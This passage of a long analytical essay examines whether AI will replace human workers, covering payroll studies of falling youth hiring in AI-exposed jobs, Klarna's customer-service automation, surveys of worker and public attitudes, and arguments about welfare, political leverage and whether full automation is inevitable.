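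These differences protect people unequally. Property protects only those who own it. Retraining helps only if there are jobs the machine cannot do, and whether there would be is disputed. The vote is the most widely shared protection and probably the strongest, although British workers had to fight for it and much of what they won came after the weavers were ruined. Leontief's comparison is therefore a fair description of what could happen to the market value of human work, but it does not predict well how people would live.

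### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case that AI will follow the pattern of earlier technologies. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet. By "normal" they mean that people will stay in control of AI and that its effects will take decades to play out, though they expect those effects to be very large.

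Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on separating four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using the products, and organisations rearrange themselves to get the full benefit. The first stage can move very fast while the last takes a generation. Factory owners who replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor gained little. They gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor and redesigned the building around the flow of work, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, courts and banks to adopt AI slowly too, because mistakes there have serious consequences. They also expect human work to consist increasingly of directing and checking AI, just as factory work came to consist of minding machines.

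Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified their theory without abandoning it, stressing in late 2025 that a normal technology need not be tame or predictable. That November they also published a list of points on which they and the *AI 2027* team agreed. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Both sides accepted that AI would remain a normal technology until it could match people at essentially everything, and that such an AI, if it arrived soon, would not be normal. This narrows the dispute considerably, because Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that workers would be safe from an Obsoleting Machine, only that nobody is about to build and deploy one.

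Robusto's comparison of how fast technologies spread is evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor. He estimates that the steam engine took about 70 years to get from its main breakthrough to widespread use, electricity about 30, the internet about 12 and generative AI about 5. He concedes that all the dates are debatable, and widespread use is only the third of Narayanan and Kapoor's stages. He cites surveys by the consultancy McKinsey, which found that the share of businesses regularly using generative AI in at least one part of their work rose from a third in 2023 to over 70 per cent in 2024. But that may mean only that a marketing department drafts its emails with a chatbot. AI was still a tiny expense for Anthropic's large customers in late 2026, so they were clearly a long way from reorganising their businesses around it.

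On the other hand, Anthropic's revenue was growing very quickly, and models that can take on week-long projects require less redesign of the workplace than electric motors did. An employer can give such a model the same brief it would have given a contractor. The slow last stage may therefore be shorter for AI than for electricity, at least in work that people already do remotely.

Workers' pay can also fall quickly even when a technology spreads slowly. The power loom was a normal technology, and it took more than forty years after Horrocks's patent for machines to weave 95 per cent of British cotton cloth. Handloom weavers' pay collapsed within the first twenty, though machines were not the only cause.

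### Generalising from a few cases

Drum also complained that people who cite history as a guide are relying on only one genuine industrial revolution, which can't predict the next one. Economists might count electricity and computers as separate revolutions, which makes three or four cases, but each later one began in an economy that the previous one had already transformed. The computer era is not especially reassuring either, as Acemoglu and Johnson note that the real wages of less educated American workers have fallen significantly since 1980.

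Like the optimists, the pessimists generalize from one case. The weavers were one trade in one country, with almost no political rights, at a time when Britain's population was growing at a record rate. An office worker in a modern democracy with unemployment insurance is in a very different position, so the weavers' disaster does not prove that workers won't recover.

Even within the cotton industry, the effects of mechanising spinning were a bad guide to the effects of mechanising weaving. Acemoglu and Johnson think that Ricardo's early optimism came partly from watching the spinners, many of whom had found new work as weavers. When machines took over weaving as well, no further step in making cloth could employ a quarter of a million people.

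## What AI has done to employment so far

By December 2026 nobody had found widespread job losses from AI in payroll or survey data, but employers in the United States and France are hiring fewer young people for the kinds of work AI can do. So far, young people have fewer of these jobs, but their pay has changed little. By contrast, the pay of handloom weavers collapsed in the 1810s while their numbers were still growing.

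### Measuring exposure

Few employers disclose what work they have given to AI, so economists usually rank occupations by their exposure to it and check whether employment grows more slowly in the most exposed ones.

A widely used ranking of occupations by exposure to language models comes from a 2024 article in *Science* by Tyna Eloundou of OpenAI and colleagues. Human raters and GPT-4 each rated the tasks on the US Labor Department's list for each occupation, based on whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering its quality. A task scores 1 if the model could do this alone, a half if it would need extra software built around it, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's exposure is the average score of its tasks. If a bookkeeper has 20 tasks, of which 6 score 1 and 8 score a half, the exposure is (6 + 4) / 20, or 0.5.

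The score is an estimate of the time AI could save. It does not depend on whether the employer buys AI, or on whether the employer uses the time saved to dismiss people or to take on more work.

### The 19 per cent gap

The best-known American evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford study of records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American workers. The study followed the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees, and sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI.

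Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. Only about half of that shortfall comes from jobs that disappeared, and the rest reflects growth in the other groups. By the same measure, the shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025.

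Older workers had no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 per cent. Across all ages, employment grew by 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth and 6 per cent in the whole sample. Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the sample, and a little over half of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. Even if AI caused the whole gap among these young workers, the missing jobs would be little more than 1 per cent of jobs in the sample.

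The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. Young workers in exposed jobs became less likely to leave or lose them after 2022, the opposite of what mass layoffs would cause. Base pay barely differed between exposed and unexposed jobs, though ADP's figures leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid office work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is best at codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures. Most of what new graduates know is of this kind. An experienced accountant also knows things that nobody has written down for a model to learn from, such as which client always sends the wrong invoices.

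### Whether AI caused it

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue that the case for blaming AI is flawed. Fabien Curto Millet is Google's chief economist, so he has an interest in the answer, but the objection is serious. Interest rates began rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and firms hire less when borrowing is expensive. If the occupations exposed to AI also suffer most when rates rise, AI would appear responsible for a fall in hiring that higher rates caused.

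The Stanford researchers tested this and several other explanations by comparing occupations for which the suspected cause was the same. The table gives their estimates of how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth. For these estimates they used a slightly different sample, made up of firms that had been with ADP since 2018.

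| What the comparison allows for | Gap, in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 4.1 |
| How much of the work people do from home | 15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.7 |

Interest rates make almost no difference, partly because the occupations most sensitive to them include construction, where AI does little. But the measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly captures effects on industries that make goods, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected office work.

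Controlling for education matters much more. It halves the gap, and controlling for all three factors makes the estimate statistically indistinguishable from zero. But it isn't clear that researchers should control for education. Young graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, in which case the smaller estimate is better. But if a degree mostly certifies the codified knowledge that AI supplies cheaply, controlling for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

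Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, which would have hurt young programmers even without AI. But the gap is much the same when technology firms or computer occupations are excluded. Employment in the most exposed jobs rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, then fell about 30 points, leaving it about 17 points below its 2018 and 2019 level. The decline continued after interest rates had peaked.

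The gap may not be as large in the country as a whole. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's large annual survey and 13.2 points in ADP's payroll data. The two sources give similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at around 21 and 23 points. They differ mainly in education, health and public administration, partly because the Bureau changed how it weights the survey. ADP's sample also leans towards large firms, and some of the missing graduates may be working at small ones.

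Summarising the revision in *No Widespread Displacement*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) add that estimates which allow for each firm's overall hiring had become more sensitive to technical choices. They do not claim to have measured what AI caused. The payroll data are good evidence of a problem for entry-level workers in professions exposed to AI, and AI is probably part of the cause, but there is no reliable figure for its share.

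### France and Canada

*Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Banque de France, the French central bank, used administrative records of hiring in France. A language model rated each occupation's exposure to AI based on its tasks, taking into account the expertise, physical presence and human contact they involve. According to *IA générative* in Le Monde Informatique, hiring of people aged 21 to 29 on permanent contracts fell 28 per cent between November 2022 and March 2026 in the most exposed occupations, such as translation and journalism, and 7.5 per cent in the least exposed. That amounts to about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year.

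Endings of permanent contracts also fell, by 23 per cent in exposed occupations and 6 per cent in the least exposed. This may explain some of the drop in hiring, since firms have fewer vacancies when fewer staff leave. Total employment at firms that reported using AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment elsewhere. An office in this position has roughly as many people as before, but its staff are getting older and it is harder to get a job there.

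Canada is a useful check because its youth job market also weakened. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, a January 2026 study by Mehdi and Frenette for Statistics Canada, found that employment had generally grown since ChatGPT's release, regardless of how exposed jobs were to AI. They warned that the pandemic's aftermath, rapid demographic change and the trade dispute with the United States could all be affecting recent trends. In November, MoneySense reported on another Statistics Canada study under the headline *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. If youth hiring falls in exposed and unexposed jobs alike, AI is unlikely to be the main cause.

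The Bank of Canada found that unemployment risk has risen since 2019 for workers highly exposed to AI, almost entirely because of trouble getting hired rather than job losses. This resembles the American and French pattern, but a trend that began in 2019 can't be mainly caused by ChatGPT.

### Layoffs blamed on AI

Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* calls layoffs from AI in Canada "largely non-existent". It cites Statistics Canada's finding that almost 90 per cent of firms that had adopted AI reported no change in employment.

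Counts of layoffs caused by AI depend on what companies choose to say. A chief executive who cuts staff because sales are weak, or because the firm overhired in 2021, looks better to investors if the announcement is about AI. Economists at DG Trésor, the French Treasury, note that the first redundancies attributed to AI came mainly in finance and computing, and that AI is sometimes a pretext. Some employers instead have an incentive to keep quiet about AI to avoid a dispute with their staff. Layoff counts also leave out jobs that firms decided not to fill, which account for most of the change according to payroll records.

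### Handing over the task or sharing it

Anthropic's Economic Index uses Claude to classify samples of what people ask Claude to do. It counts a conversation as automation if the user hands over a task and takes the result, and as augmentation if the user works through the task with the model, asks it to check something or tries to learn. In the index published in January 2026, 52 per cent of conversations in the consumer app were augmentation and 45 per cent automation. A few months earlier, automation had been slightly more common.

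Businesses that build Claude into their own software use it mostly for automation, which made up about 77 per cent of such use in the September 2025 release of the Anthropic Economic Index. The share is lower among people who use Claude directly, partly because a program that sends Claude invoices in bulk has no need for a conversation. Still, the difference suggests that employees tend to stay involved in the work when they choose how to use AI, and that firms more often remove the person from the step. The index covers only Anthropic's customers.

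The Stanford researchers joined these figures to the payroll data. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment was about 10 per cent lower for each standard deviation increase in automation in an occupation's use of Claude. Augmentation had no clear relation to employment in that age group, and was associated with slightly higher employment among workers over 40. High interest rates would be unlikely to produce that pattern, so it is probably the study's best evidence that AI is involved.

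### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the usual example of a firm that replaced people with AI and later reconsidered. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality. Klarna began recruiting again so that customers could always reach a person.

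The rehiring was real but small. Klarna kept the assistant, and in November 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents. Its workforce had shrunk from about 5,500 in 2022 to about 2,900, mostly because it did not replace people who left. Siemiatkowski's admission supports Doctorow's view that bosses buy AI that can't fully do the job, while the headcount supports Lovely's view of what employers want. The headcount is imperfect evidence, though, because Klarna had cut about a tenth of its staff in May 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and it was preparing for a stock market listing while it publicised its savings from AI.

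### Telling a failing project from an early one

These figures don't show what AI developers want. A gap in graduate hiring would look the same whether OpenAI was trying to replace workers, regretted the job losses, or had never thought about them. The figures are evidence about whether AI can replace people at scale, but so far they are consistent with either of two outcomes. AI may take over some routine junior work and then stall, or this may be the first stage of a much larger change.

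METR's time horizon for software tasks grew many times over between early 2025 and late 2026, while the Stanford gap widened by only four points between July 2025 and June 2026. Something other than capability is holding employers back. A Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms by Genre and Parpais (2026) found that 67 per cent of those with 20 or more staff used generative AI early that year, but only 31 per cent of the firms using it had seen any productivity gain. The firms expected a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

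If the effort to replace human labour is failing, the gap in junior hiring should level off even as firms use AI more heavily. Employers would start hiring juniors again once they found they had nobody to promote, and more of them would follow Klarna in bringing people back. If the effort is still at an early stage, the gap should spread to experienced workers, and people should start losing jobs as well as failing to get them. Output matters too, because a firm that cuts staff while its sales fall is probably just in trouble, whereas one that keeps growing with fewer people has found another way to do their work.

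Average wages would be a poor guide to whether AI is on course to replace human labour. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages rise until machines can do more than half of all tasks, so a few years of rising pay would be consistent with either outcome.

Some of the spread to older workers will happen simply because the people affected are ageing. Those who were not hired at 24 in 2023 are missing from the 27-year-old workforce in 2026, so the gap will move up the age groups by one year every year even if AI has no further effect. Employment among 26- to 30-year-olds is already about 4 per cent lower for each standard deviation of automation, which ageing alone could explain. Ageing could not explain a sudden gap among 40-year-olds, or a rise in the rate at which they leave or lose jobs in the most exposed occupations, but neither had appeared in the payroll data by June 2026.

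## Whether people want machines that replace workers

Lovely's publisher says on his behalf that "almost none of us want this vast transformation to succeed", and the sixth step of his argument depends on something close to that being true. Payroll records can't settle this, because they can show whether AI is replacing people but not whether anyone wants it to.

People can dislike the prospect of machines that replace workers for different reasons. A hotel cleaner might be glad to let a robot scrub the bathrooms, dread losing the wage, and have no opinion on whether companies should build machines that can do every job. Surveys usually measure only one of these attitudes, so their results can seem to conflict when they don't.

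### Plenty and freedom from drudgery

The hopeful case is much older than AI. Keynes (1930), writing during a slump, predicted in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high a century later. He thought people would by then have enough for their basic needs and would rather spend their energy on something other than earning. He used the phrase "technological unemployment" for job losses that occur when inventions save labour faster than people can find new uses for it, and he expected it to be temporary.

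Keynes worried about leisure and did not want to abolish work altogether. He quoted an old cleaner's epitaph for herself, in which she looks forward to doing "nothing for ever and ever", and suspected that hard-working people long for leisure only until they get it. His evidence was the idle rich of his day, most of whom he thought had "failed disastrously" at living without duties or ties. He wrote that everybody would need some work to be content, and suggested sharing out the remaining work in a fifteen-hour week.

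Greater wealth doesn't produce leisure by itself. Incomes in Britain and America have risen roughly as much as Keynes expected, but the working week is still far longer than the fifteen hours he predicted. His biographer Robert Skidelsky points out in Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* that hours stopped falling in the 1980s and that the well-off have taken most of the productivity gains since then.

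Mechanize's founders want people to have plenty without working even fifteen hours a week. In their essay on life after work, Barnett and the other founders compare paid work today with child labour. Farm children used to start helping at about five because their families could not afford to leave them idle. As machines made families richer, parents stopped sending children to work, and governments built schools and outlawed most child labour. The founders suggest that future laws might treat all human labour as "superfluous or even inhumane".

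Hardly anyone thinks that children lost anything valuable when they stopped working in mills, so the comparison with child labour deserves an answer. The best answer is probably that families could do without a child's wage because the parents were earning more, whereas a machine that could do any job might leave nobody in the household with a wage.

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to bring more than free time, including medical cures that could greatly lengthen billions of lives, and perhaps an end to chronic pain. They illustrate full automation with cleaning. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, while a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there.

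Medicine is the strongest part of the founders' case, because a patient with an incurable disease has an urgent reason to want faster research and may not care who does it. But people can want AI to speed up research without wanting it to do bookkeeping too. The founders think the great inventions will come from automating all the industries that research depends on, and that would include a lot of bookkeeping.

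Much of their essay argues that full automation will come whether people like it or not, but that would not make it desirable. The Cosmos Institute, which wants AI that "keeps the future human", calls this belief in inevitability "technocalvinism" and objects that it excuses the people speeding up the technology.

### Work as a vocation

Conti thinks that life without necessary work would demoralise people even if they were all rich. In an essay for Compact, he argues that a vocation depends on believing that one's work makes a difference. A surgeon gets a sense of purpose from healing the sick, but wouldn't get it by operating only for that feeling, without caring whether patients recovered. Conti takes this idea from the philosopher Jon Elster, who wrote about states that people reach only as a by-product of aiming at something else. Once a machine can operate better than the surgeon, Conti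 argues, the surgeon can no longer believe that operating matters. Surgery then becomes a hobby, and he thinks people need more than hobbies.

This argument isn't about income, so a generous pension would not answer it. Conti felt some of the loss himself when he gave Claude the sources for an article he was planning and it came close to his own conclusions within minutes, which he found "phenomenally deflating". The software engineer in Jacobin's review is bothered by something similar, though he still has his job.

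But Conti is too quick to conclude that work becomes pointless once a machine can do it better. Most surgeons have colleagues who could operate just as well, and they still find their work worthwhile. They are right to, because each operation they do leaves a colleague free to treat somebody else. The same is true if the colleague is a machine in short supply, as in Smith's argument from comparative advantage. A person's work would stop making a difference only if machines were so plentiful that it freed none of them for other tasks. Wages would collapse under roughly the same conditions, so most people would probably lose their vocation and their pay at about the same time.

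Retired people are a partial counterexample. Many are happy without a job, and some spend years looking forward to leaving one. But they usually have a working life to look back on, so their contentment is weak evidence of how someone would feel at 25 if nobody had ever needed their work.

Unpaid care is a better test. A parent reading a bedtime story is probably worse at it than an actor on a recording, but the child wants the parent, so a machine could not take over by reading better. The parent also knows that the reading matters. People can therefore meet Conti's standard without an employer. But this applies only to people who have somebody to look after, and some of them would like more help. A man who gets up four times a night for a mother with dementia might be very grateful for a machine that could do some of the work.

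Conti's examples are mostly mathematicians, scientists, surgeons and writers, though he says many people who work in obscurity feel the same. Some clearly do. In *The real risk of AI* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2026), Sarah O'Connor, who writes about work for the *Financial Times*, describes Petr, who translates subtitles from English into Czech. Czech has a formal and an informal word for "you", so Petr has to decide when two characters know each other well enough to switch. He also enjoys the puzzle of making an English pun work in Czech. Translators like him feel they are losing the parts of the job they enjoy most.

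But almost fifteen years ago, O'Connor also interviewed workers at one of Amazon's first British warehouses. Some told her they felt treated like robots, and she wondered why the company didn't bring in actual robots. "Not every job has to be mourned," she says. The warehouse workers would mainly miss the pay. A machine that could do any job would take Petr's work as well as theirs, so it would free some people from jobs they hate but also take away jobs that others love.

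### Leverage over employers and governments

Workers can bargain because they can withhold their labour. In Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced*, Doctorow describes bosses who think they are driving the car but suspect they are in the back seat with a toy steering wheel. The business carries on if the boss stays at home but stops if the workers do. Doctorow thinks much of AI's appeal to bosses is the promise of connecting the toy wheel to the car.

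Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, apply the same reasoning to governments. They argue that states and companies look after ordinary people partly because those people produce taxes and profits, and partly because they can remove the powerful by voting or revolting. If AI produced nearly all the taxes and profits, governments would gain little by making people more productive. Parents might still want human teachers, but the state would have less reason to fund schools. The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries with a lot of oil or minerals to neglect citizens whose taxes they don't need.

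*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that votes would count for less too. Governments have always needed people to serve as soldiers, police and officials, and those people can refuse orders. A government with automated security forces would have less to fear from a mutiny or a protest. Elections could continue, but politicians could increasingly leave AI to draft and interpret laws that few voters could follow. Companies that profited from replacing people could spend some of the money on lobbying, so the economic change would help cause the political one.

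The evidence from resource-rich states is mixed. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 a person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. Deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers in such states decide how much to share according to the threats they see to their own survival. If that is right, even people without a vote can have some leverage, but automated security forces would weaken it.

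Norway is better evidence that votes can protect people. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 a person. Drago and Laine also cite research which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those which were already fairly democratic did not. However, oil supplies only about 30 per cent of the Norwegian state's revenue. Much of the rest comes from people who work, so the state has never been able to neglect them.

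Barnett and colleagues reply that rich democracies already support many people who do not work. Over the past century, public social spending in developed countries has grown from under 10 per cent of national output to between 15 and 35 per cent, and much of it goes to the elderly, disabled people and parents of young children. Pensioners can't strike, but they vote and many own property, and politicians are usually wary of cutting their pensions. After full automation most voters would be in a similar position, and a party proposing to abandon them would have trouble winning an election.

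The founders calculate that if American output and tax revenue rose tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. Paying roughly 270 million adults that much would cost about $40 trillion a year, which is more than the country's current annual output but about an eighth of its output after a tenfold rise.

Their model of the future is Qatar, where citizens are about 6 per cent of the workforce, can retire at 50 and receive pensions of at least $5,700 a month. Qatar is an odd choice, since it is a monarchy that lives on oil and gas. Its citizens are comfortable because their rulers choose to share the money, which is the dependence that Drago and Laine fear. But Qatar is also a problem for Drago and Laine's argument, because migrants do most of the country's work and have much less power than the citizens. This suggests that being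 needed does not guarantee leverage, and that legal status matters at least as much.

Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, expects that welfare systems would survive full automation for some years out of habit and then decay. People support them now partly because anyone might lose a job. The few who still had influence would not share that risk, and might start to regard everyone else as freeloaders. By then, the rest of the population would have no way to force a change. He points to America's recent cuts to foreign aid as a sign that rich countries will drop even small expenses. But the people who depended on that aid could not vote in American elections, while American pensioners could, and they kept their pensions. His example therefore supports the view that votes protect people, at least while governments still need to win them. Leicht's point about timing is more useful, because if the decay took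 decades, ten comfortable years would be little evidence that welfare would last.

### What workers want to hand over

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks that people do on computers. Each person rated only familiar tasks from their own occupation. The researchers asked them, if an AI system could do the task completely, "how much do you want it to do it for you?" Answers ran from 1 ("not at all") through 3 ("moderately") to 5 ("entirely"). Before answering, the workers had to consider whether they enjoyed the task and whether they worried about their jobs.

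The average answer was above 3 on 46.1 per cent of the tasks. Few tasks drew strong feelings either way. About 7 per cent averaged 4 or more, and about 6 per cent averaged 2 or less. Workers in arts, design and media wanted automation for only 17.1 per cent of their tasks. One of them hoped AI would make the work less tedious but added, "No content creation."

The researchers asked about AI doing a task "for you", which suggests that the worker is still employed and has something else to do. The most common reason for wanting automation, given in 69 per cent of the favourable answers, was that it would free time for more valuable work. That reason would make little sense for a worker who expected to lose the job along with the task.

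The researchers also asked how much the worker and the AI would need to collaborate. In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers most often preferred an equal partnership with AI. On nearly half the tasks, they wanted more human involvement than AI experts thought necessary. This is fairly clear evidence that people want relief from particular tasks but also want to stay involved.

In recorded interviews about how they pictured using AI at work, only about 6 per cent of participants mentioned losing their jobs (23 per cent of the 28 per cent who said something negative). But Shao and colleagues collected the answers between January and May 2025, when AI agents were far weaker than they are now, and recruited people through Prolific, Upwork and LinkedIn, whose users are probably comfortable with technology. They also acknowledge that some workers may have held back for fear of losing their jobs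 or of surveillance.

To see whether start-ups were building what workers wanted, Shao and colleagues used a language model to match companies backed by Y Combinator, a well-known technology investor, with the tasks in the survey. Start-ups were about as common for tasks that workers wanted to keep as for those they wanted to give up, and 41 per cent of the matches were with tasks that workers had little wish to automate. The matching is rough, but the result fits the obvious explanation that employers, rather than workers, choose and pay for the software.

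Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026) reports on an April survey of 2,400 office workers and executives in America, Britain and the rest of Europe, in which 29 per cent of employees admitted to sabotaging their firm's AI strategy. Of those, 30 per cent blamed fear for their jobs, which is about 9 per cent of all employees surveyed. The figure is shaky because one of the two firms behind the survey sells AI to businesses and counted refusing to use a tool as sabotage.

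### What the public thinks about other people's jobs

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked the public about automating whole occupations. Their working paper, *Performance or Principle* (2025), distinguishes two kinds of resistance, according to its abstract as quoted in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026). Some people object to automating a job because they think AI would do it badly, and they may change their minds when AI improves. Others object on principle, however good the AI gets.

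According to Poznań University of Economics and Business' *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, 2,357 respondents accepted automation for about 30 per cent of 940 occupations. The figure rose to 58 per cent when they had to imagine AI that was cheaper and more efficient than a person. Between 94 and 96 per cent of respondents supported AI as a tool that helps people work. Allwork.Space's *Americans Support AI Taking 30% Of Jobs, According to New Study* (2026) adds that resistance was strong for jobs that involve trust, care and human meaning. Many people, then, seem to regard automation of a minority of occupations as wrong, not just premature.

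These results are hard to reconcile with Lovely's claim that almost nobody wants the transformation, since the public would accept automating more than half of all occupations once the machines were good enough. People would protect some jobs on principle, but Lovely's definition of an Obsoleting Machine already allows for those exceptions.

Friis and Riley collected 23,570 ratings, ten from each respondent but only about 25 for each occupation, so their results for any single job are very rough. The overall percentages are more reliable. Respondents were also mostly judging other people's jobs, and automation is easier to approve of when it will happen to somebody else. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that Americans expected AI to cause job losses but that workers did not think their own jobs would disappear. A person who thinks AI could take over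 tax preparation may also assume that tax preparers will find other work.

Based on the study, the HBS AI Institute, a research group at Harvard Business School, suggests that in morally sensitive work, companies present AI as helping workers rather than replacing them. Altman's message in 2026 was much the same.

### Opinion on AI in general

In June 2025, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021, according to Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025). Quinnipiac University (2026) also found more concern than excitement in March 2026, including about AI in the workforce and about data centres. Worry about data centres is weak evidence of whether people want machines that replace workers, though, because someone can object to a nearby building that uses a lot of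 water and electricity and still hope a chatbot will take over the dullest parts of their job.

How negative people sound depends a lot on the question. The table compares Pew results with some from the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), which asked about the use of AI in science and technology. The two Pew figures on human abilities are from the 2025 survey, and the one on society is from a later poll quoted by Salon.

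| Subject of the question | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society (Pew) | 16% | 40% |
| AI's effect on people's ability to think creatively (Pew) | 16% | 53% |
| AI's effect on people's ability to form meaningful relationships (Pew) | 5% | 50% |
| Life for the average person with AI in science and technology (Wisconsin) | 45.4% | 34.9% |
| Unintended outcomes of AI in science and technology (Wisconsin) | 51.7% | 69.5% |

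The last row adds up to more than 100 per cent because people in the Wisconsin survey could agree that AI would have both valuable and harmful unintended outcomes. Americans seem most hopeful about AI's effect on science and most pessimistic about its effect on human relationships. They may therefore want the medical cures in Mechanize's essay while sharing some of Conti's worries. But none of these questions is about work, so someone who disliked AI because of fake videos or cheating in schools would give the same answers as someone who feared for their job.

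### The poll on superintelligence

Campaigners against superintelligence often cite a poll of 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, and that 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns for limits on AI, and it released the poll alongside an open letter calling for a ban. The sample is large enough to give a margin of error of about two percentage points, but the answers are hard to interpret.

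The institute's president, Max Tegmark, told reporters that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", according to Fortune (2025). That figure counts everyone outside the 5 per cent as an opponent, including people who were undecided or wanted only modest regulation. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* breaks the 64 per cent down into 30 per cent who thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI and 34 per cent who would allow it once developers had shown that they could control it and make it safe.

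The 30 per cent matter most for Lovely's purposes because they oppose the machine itself. The 34 per cent want proof of safety, and a perfectly obedient system might well satisfy them even if it put every bookkeeper and bus driver out of work. Some of them would surely object to those job losses, but the poll doesn't show how many.

### Testing Lovely's claim

Whether Lovely is right that almost nobody wants the Project to succeed depends on what success means. Many people want to hand over tedious tasks, and the workers in Shao's survey want this for nearly half of their tasks. Many employers want much more than that. Lovely is probably right that almost nobody wants most people to lose their wages and get nothing in return, but this judgment rests more on common sense than on measurement, because none of these surveys included a question about it.

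The difficult case is the future Mechanize offers, in which machines do all the work and everybody is still well off. Leicht suspects that most people would reject it if they heard the terms and the odds. Friis and Riley's 58 per cent suggests that a fair number might accept it, at least for other people's jobs. Conti would refuse even with a guaranteed income, while a warehouse worker who felt treated like a robot might accept at once if the guarantee were believable. To measure how much of the opposition is about money, a pollster could describe a machine able to do every job, including the respondent's own, ask half the sample to assume that their income was safe and the other half to assume that it was not, and compare the answers.

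The number of opponents also doesn't show how strongly they feel. Lovely argues in *Sam Altman Would Hate It* that the people in charge won't stop the Project unless enough people demand it. Someone who tells a pollster that nobody should ever build superhuman AI may not rank the issue above rent or health care at the next election.

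## Proposals to stop, slow or redirect the effort

Mechanize's founders argue, in the same essay that promises medical cures, that somebody is bound to build the machines and that public opposition, however strong, could not prevent it. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. Barriers can delay the stream, but it will still reach the bottom. If they are right, the only proposals worth discussing are those for sharing the proceeds.

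### Whether full automation is inevitable

The founders argue, partly from history, that an invention appears soon after its ingredients become available, whoever is working on it. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Ten years earlier, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray had filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. By the founders' estimate, the computing power needed for GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model in 2022.

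The rest of the founders' argument is economic. They say a machine that needs no worker can do more, at lower cost, than a tool that needs one, so a country that refuses full automation will fall behind countries that accept it. They therefore call the choice between AI that replaces workers and AI that assists them a "false choice".

They also discuss technologies that people have restricted. Countries could hold back nuclear power, they argue, because coal, gas and hydroelectricity did the same job at a similar price. States kept building nuclear weapons because these had no substitute. They accept that human cloning seems to be a counterexample, but consider it a weak one because cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage.

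The historical cases are less helpful than they look. A list of simultaneous inventions can't include anything that nobody chose to pursue. Hall also did his experiments in a woodshed, whereas training a frontier model takes data centres that few companies can afford and that governments can easily find. Encryption software, another of the founders' examples, spread despite American controls because anyone could copy it. That is a good comparison for a model whose weights are already on the internet, but not for the effort to train the next one.

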